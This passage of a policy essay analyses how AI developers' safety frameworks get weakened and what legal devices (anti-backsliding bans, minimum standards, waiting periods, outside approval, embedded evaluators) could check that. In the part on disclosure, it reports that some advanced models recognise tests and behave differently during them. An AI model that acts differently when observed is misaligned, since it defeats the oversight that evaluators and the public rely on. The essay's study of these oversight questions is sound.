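Another concern is letting the companies design the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic currently leads the race it wants to slow. A shared limit on the pace of development could help the leader stay ahead, which is a reason to have someone other than the companies set the limit, though not to reject it.

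Rules for American companies might not be enough either. Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so China would probably have to agree too. If Lifland is right, a purely domestic rule makes a promise easier to keep only for as long as the lead lasts.

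### Binding every developer or only those that promised

A ban on weakening constrains only developers that have made promises, so it doesn't treat all developers equally. Suppose three developers have made different promises about their biology filters.

| Developer's promise | Under a ban on weakening | Under a common minimum of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Must stay at 99% | May drop to 95% |
| 90% | Must stay at 90% | Must rise to 95% |
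| None | Has no duty | Must reach 95% |

A ban on weakening commitments would put the heaviest duty on the most careful developer, while one that had promised nothing could compete without any safety filter. The ban would require nothing of a company without a framework, such as Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud in summer 2026. Other companies would learn to promise as little as possible.

A common minimum avoids most of this because it applies to developers however little they promise. But it also lets the first developer withdraw four percentage points of protection it had already promised.

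The ban on weakening and the minimum standard work better together than separately. The first developer would have to stay at 99%, while its rivals would have to reach at least 95%. Its extra burden would be much smaller than if a rival could release a model with no filter. In the theoretical model, the minimum standard makes the strict promise less burdensome to keep, so the ban is less likely to deter developers from making it.

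Amodei's legislative proposals would also apply whether or not a developer had promised anything. They include mandatory risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. That liability gives a developer little reason to promise less, though a plaintiff might cite a broken promise as evidence of carelessness.

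Congress has not passed such a law. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), Stanton expects the prospects to improve when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though the White House may resist.

### Frameworks as disclosures

Some people who follow safety frameworks closely value them mainly for transparency. In their view, a framework shows how a company currently weighs danger against cost, but offers much less assurance about the future than people tend to think. When nobody understands a risk well in advance, a developer may learn more as the danger approaches and reasonably decide that a lower standard is enough. A strict ban on weakening could make frameworks less transparent, because a company that can't weaken its commitments later has a reason to write a framework that reveals little.

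A developer that is about to miss a requirement has an obvious motive to decide that the requirement was too strict, and this biased judgment can look the same to outsiders as a sound one. Anthropic's late change to its ASL-3 security standard may have corrected an unrealistic rule, but the timing made that hard for outsiders to judge.

Transparency also takes time to work. If a developer publishes a weaker biology threshold three months before a launch, biologists can explain why it is too weak and customers can ask questions, but if it publishes the change on launch day, their objections come too late to affect the launch. So even someone who sees frameworks purely as disclosures has a reason to oppose weakening a rule just before it applies. A developer could, for example, let the public comment for 60 days before any weakening took effect. This wait would restrict the developer far less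 than a permanent lock, so it should deter few promises.

Rost, in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), doubts that disclosure will be enough for the most capable models. Rost compared six ways of overseeing AI, including US courts' use of sentencing software and developers' voluntary commitments, and judged the voluntary commitments weakest in institutional design. The maker of sentencing software keeps its method secret, which a court could solve by ordering disclosure. But some advanced models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. A developer could honestly report that such a model had passed every test its framework required, and readers still wouldn't know how the model behaved outside tests.

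## Applying the legal rules to actual framework revisions

The Clean Water Act, Hungary's constitution, trade agreements and California's rules on staff policies don't stop an AI developer from rewriting its safety framework, but a legislature could borrow from any of them. Three revisions show how differently the borrowed rules would work. Anthropic removed its pause promise in February 2026, OpenAI added a competitor clause in April 2025, and Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for automated AI research in September 2025.

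The results below are reached by analogy and are not statements of law. They assume that the rule binds the developer itself, that the baseline is the previous version of its framework, and that an outsider can bring a complaint.

| Rule | Anthropic removes its pause promise | OpenAI adds its competitor clause | Google DeepMind removes "2x" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban with exceptions, as in the Clean Water Act | Probably forbids it | Probably forbids it | Unclear |
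| Proportionality review, as in Hungary | Probably forbids it, because a narrower change was possible | Probably allows it | Forbids it unless the company gives a good reason |
| Trade clause | Forbids it if a competitive purpose is enough, but probably not if the complainant must prove an effect | The same, until OpenAI uses the clause | Probably allows it |
| Reasonable time and notice, as in *Asmus* | Allows it after notice | Allows it after notice | Allows it after notice that mentions the change |

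### The ban and its exceptions

Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause fit the Clean Water Act's exceptions badly. The company said it might be unable to build some of the higher safeguards alone. Under the Act, a mill can get a weaker permit if its treatment equipment falls short, but only after installing the equipment and running it properly. Anthropic had also promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, so the difficulty of building them might justify lower safeguards but can't justify removing that promise.

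The flood exception applies only if the mill has no reasonable remedy. Anthropic could compare its rivals' speed to a flood, since both are beyond a company's control, but it had an expensive remedy, which was to pause.

OpenAI's clause resembles a permit that limits a mill to 10 kilograms of pollutant a day but allows 15 whenever the mill across the river discharges more. That permit is weaker than a flat limit of 10, even if the other mill never does so. None of the Act's exceptions covers a competitor's pollution, so a similar ban on backsliding would probably forbid the clause as soon as it was added.

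The removal of "2x" is harder to challenge because Google DeepMind had offered it only as an example of a substantial acceleration. Zhu's coding rules treat a list that begins with "including" as part of a commitment, but treat one that begins with "for example" as an illustration that the commitment doesn't depend on. The company could say that the meaning of "substantially" hasn't changed. It could even decide that a 1.5-fold acceleration is substantial, which would make the threshold stricter. A complainant would have a stronger case against the removal of "can or" from the same threshold, because that change plainly narrowed it.

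A number in a developer's public claim makes it much easier for outsiders to identify a small gap between the claim and the evidence, as a dispute over Anthropic's risk report shows. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report expressed less confidence. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

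### Reasons that a Hungarian court might accept

Hungary's Constitutional Court first asks whether a guarantee has become less effective in practice. Dropping the "2x" resembles abolishing permits for household wells, because the rule survives but violations become harder to detect. Google DeepMind did not explain why it had dropped the figure, so it would lose unless it could supply a reason. It might say that nobody can measure the speed of research reliably. The court could then ask why the company had not replaced the figure with a better measure.

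Anthropic argued that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful developers. That is a stronger reason than saving paperwork, but it is hard to show that Anthropic had to remove its promise to pause altogether. Williams and Freund describe three options: keep the promise and pause when necessary, keep it but use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its model added little risk even if it added a lot.

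That is a good argument for rewriting the escape clause. But Anthropic could have suspended its pause promise only while a rival had a comparable model without comparable safeguards, and asked an outsider to confirm that one did. A court that insists on the narrowest effective change would probably cite that option.

OpenAI's clause is close to this narrower version because it limits when and how far the company may reduce safeguards. French legislators similarly succeeded with their pesticide law once they narrowed it. But even a narrow exception can do great harm when a company uses it, so a court would need to review each use as well as the text.

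### Competition and notice

The trade clause gives the strangest results because it depends on a change's link to competition, not on how much protection people lose. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were responding to what rivals might do, so a test of purpose would probably catch them. Google DeepMind would probably escape because it gave no reason for removing its figure, and developers would soon learn to explain less about their changes.

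A test of effect would catch even fewer changes. The complainant would have to show that Anthropic had gained an advantage by not pausing, but nobody knows whether the old policy would ever have made it pause. OpenAI gains an advantage only if it uses its clause. If the right to complain were limited to other developers, as trade agreements limit it to governments, those developers might prefer to lower their own safeguards rather than complain.

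The *Asmus* rule would not permanently stop any of the three changes. Anthropic had kept some form of its pause promise for 29 months and OpenAI had kept its first framework for about 16, compared with Pacific Bell's six years. A court might find 16 months long enough for a document that OpenAI had labelled "Beta". Notice would be a bigger problem. Pacific Bell gave its managers several months, whereas Anthropic's policy lets it publish a new version as late as the day that version takes effect. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, and no one could tell from that wording that it had removed a figure.

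The rule's protection for vested benefits, such as pensions already earned, might help more. By analogy, a developer could not cancel a duty that one of its models had already triggered. If Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the old threshold for doing a junior researcher's job, Anthropic would still have owed an affirmative case about that model after version 3.0 removed the requirement. But Anthropic had decided two weeks before the revision that the model was below the threshold, so a complainant would have had to challenge that decision.

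### When a developer removes one commitment and adds another

Even with the previous version as the baseline, a reviewer must decide which parts of it to compare. Anthropic's version 3.0 removed the pause promise but added regular Risk Reports, a public roadmap and a promise to try to match rivals' better safeguards. Williams and Freund think the reports and roadmap help compensate for the loss. Existing laws suggest three ways to judge that claim.

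| Method | Legal model | Result for version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each commitment separately | US appliance standards | A weakening, whatever Anthropic added |
| Compare the whole package | EU directive on fixed-term work | Depends on how much a Risk Report is worth compared with a pause |
| Allow a trade only within the same risk | Section 193 of the Clean Air Act | A weakening, unless an addition does the same job as the pause |

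Comparing each commitment separately is simple, but it would stop a developer from replacing an obsolete test with a better one. Comparing whole packages of commitments avoids this but gives a court little guidance.

The Clean Air Act's method seems best. A new safety commitment should offset an old one only if it does at least as much against the same danger. A better biology test could replace an older one, but a Risk Report could not replace a pause, because a pause stops a dangerous model while a report only discloses the danger. Williams and Freund expect that a developer would face less reaction for admitting to unacceptable risk in a report than for breaking its promise to pause. Risk Reports might still partly offset the loss of the affirmative case, since they may contain some of the same analysis.

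The result also depends on whether the revision is compared with what the developer had promised or with what it was already doing. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it had already built, so it lowered nothing relative to its existing practice. The promise is usually the better baseline for AI, because the most dangerous models are probably still to come and today's safeguards were not designed for them.

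Anthropic's old policy started with high safeguards and had an escape clause that let the company lower them, whereas the new policy starts with lower safeguards that the company may raise. If a rival is obviously racing ahead without protection, both policies may lead to the same safeguards. But when nobody knows what the rival is doing, which is common, the old policy kept the high safeguards and the new one leaves them out. An anti-regression rule should therefore treat such a change of default as a weakening, even if the old exceptions could have led to the same safeguards.

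### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes the most modest possible reform, an "enumeration duty". A developer would have to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would meet the duty, but Zhu warns that developers could comply in form only, by marking every edit without flagging the important ones. California's attorney general could enforce the duty if legislators added it to SB 53. The EU's AI Office already receives each new framework from developers that signed its code, so it could check their lists against the text.

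The duty would have made the biggest difference at Google DeepMind, which would have had to say that it had removed the "2x" and whether this loosened the threshold. Anthropic had already announced the end of its pause promise, but a list would have revealed smaller losses. For example, the company moved its security-audit commitments to a separate compliance document without linking the two in its account of the revision. OpenAI had listed its competitor clause but not the loss of its promise to give outsiders access. In Zhu's disclosure figures, developers failed to clearly announce 23 of 31 removals.

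Developers would choose their own labels, and some would call a weakening "neutral". Even so, a regulator can check the word "strengthened" against the text more easily than "sharpened", and SB 53 already bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A list takes little work to write and leaves a developer free to correct mistakes, so it should discourage few promises. But it can't stop a developer from openly weakening its framework.

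### A waiting period

A statute could keep a developer's old safety framework in force for 60 days after the developer announces a weaker one. If the developer followed the new version before then, the attorney general could ask a court to stop it. SB 53, by contrast, lets a developer make the change first and publish it up to 30 days later.

Under a 60-day rule, version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework would have taken effect on 25 April 2026 instead of 24 February. Any model assessed between those dates would have been held to the old threshold for automated research, and Anthropic was already finding it difficult to rule out that its models had reached it. A waiting period is most useful against late revisions like this one, made when models may be close to a threshold.

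The wait would have changed less at OpenAI, where it would have delayed the competitor clause by two months. Applying the wait to each use of the clause would restrict OpenAI more, but a rival could get far ahead during the 60 days. At Google DeepMind, the wait would have started only if someone had recognised that removing the figure weakened the framework, so this design needs a list of changes.

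It also needs an exception for safeguards that do harm, such as a filter that stops a hospital from identifying a poison. The developer could switch off the filter at once and justify the decision to the regulator afterwards. Announcements should expire if the developer doesn't act on them within a few months. Otherwise, a developer could announce every weakening it might ever want and keep them in reserve.

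### Outside approval

A stronger rule would require someone outside management to approve each revision that weakens a framework. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy already requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report if the company goes ahead with a model partly because of how its risk compares with that of other developers' models. The trustees have no such power over revisions that weaken the policy, but giving it to them would be a fairly small step.

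A statute could give a regulator the power to approve changes to a company's safety framework, and courts could enforce that power. If the power came only from the company's own policy, the company might be able to remove it.

Requiring outside approval might not have preserved the pause promise. Williams and Freund came to accept much of Anthropic's case for dropping it, and other informed outsiders might have done the same. But an approver could have demanded something in return, such as the minimum staffing for safety goals that Williams and Freund suggested. It could also have required OpenAI to get independent confirmation of a rival's safeguards before using its clause, and asked Google DeepMind what would replace the "2x".

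The hardest part is finding an approver with enough expertise and independence. Anthropic argued in early 2026 that no well-established organisations existed to review Risk Reports more broadly. Williams and Freund replied that a promise to work with such organisations would help create them. A weak approver could make things worse, because a developer could cite the approver's consent as proof that a bad change was safe.

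### A statutory floor

A statutory floor would set a common minimum for every developer, and a regulator would enforce it with penalties or a power to block dangerous models. The floor would not have forbidden any of the three edits, but it would have limited their effects.

If the law had required developers to stop training when they lacked adequate protection, Anthropic would have gained little freedom by deleting its own promise. OpenAI could not have used its competitor clause to go below the legal minimum, and it would have had fewer occasions to use the clause because its rivals would have had to meet the same minimum. If the law had contained its own measure of accelerated research, the loss of Google DeepMind's "2x" measure would have mattered less.

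Since Anthropic says it can't afford to act alone, Williams and Freund argue that it should have been pushing harder for regulation.

The difficulty is deciding what the floor should require. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too immature to support much of the auditing now being discussed. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and companies seldom make standardised claims that an auditor could prove or disprove. This is a strong objection to writing a numerical limit for that risk into law now, but a much weaker one to requiring minimum security measures or testing before staff use a model, because an inspector can check whether a company has done these things.

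### Embedded evaluators as monitors

Many weakenings happen in a company's practice and never appear in its framework, so someone inside the company has a better chance of noticing them. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that each leading developer admit a team of outside evaluators to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the team's equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports.

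OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a programme on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research and Transluce have published some of their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

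| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
| Publication | Risk assessments, with no company veto | Two reports | A report on released models only |
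| Company's control over evidence | Can redact non-public information | Can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions of non-public information |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can also take a dispute to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted report. OpenAI approves the members of Transluce's team but doesn't pay them.

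Conversations with staff are another weak point. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo Research from publishing information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees without prior approval contact the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An employee who wanted to reveal that a team had stopped running a promised test might well stay silent.

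Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI did not mention that pledge when it presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord. If the assessors' access doesn't improve, OpenAI will have weakened a public promise that was never in its framework.

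Anthropic's broader access has already produced a public disagreement over the early warning threshold. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions.

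Redactions should be less of a problem when an evaluator checks whether a company has kept a commitment. METR could report that a developer promised quarterly tests and skipped one without revealing how the test works. The timing of publication could matter more. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that a hacker could exploit, but it could also let a company repair a broken promise before the public learns of it.

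Evaluators would need a broader assignment to monitor backsliding. METR's posts from January to early November 2026 include reviews of risk reports, models and monitoring systems, but none of a framework revision. Zhu points out that an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every silent change as the new baseline. An evaluator should therefore have every earlier version and report any commitment that the company has stopped keeping or has begun to interpret differently. That might have helped in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, where outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's reading of its framework was new.

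METR could also help with competitor clauses, because it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It might be able to confirm that one company's safeguards were weaker than the other's without revealing how either system works. Both companies would have to agree to this, and METR would have to keep each company's secrets from the other.

The critic SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also once said, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it hadn't meant to claim it was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". Staffing may be the easiest problem to solve, since METR raised about $71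 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors when they become inconvenient. A developer could give evaluators more security by signing a multi-year contract that it can't end early, much as clothing brands did in Bangladesh. A statute could go further and require every large developer to admit evaluators.
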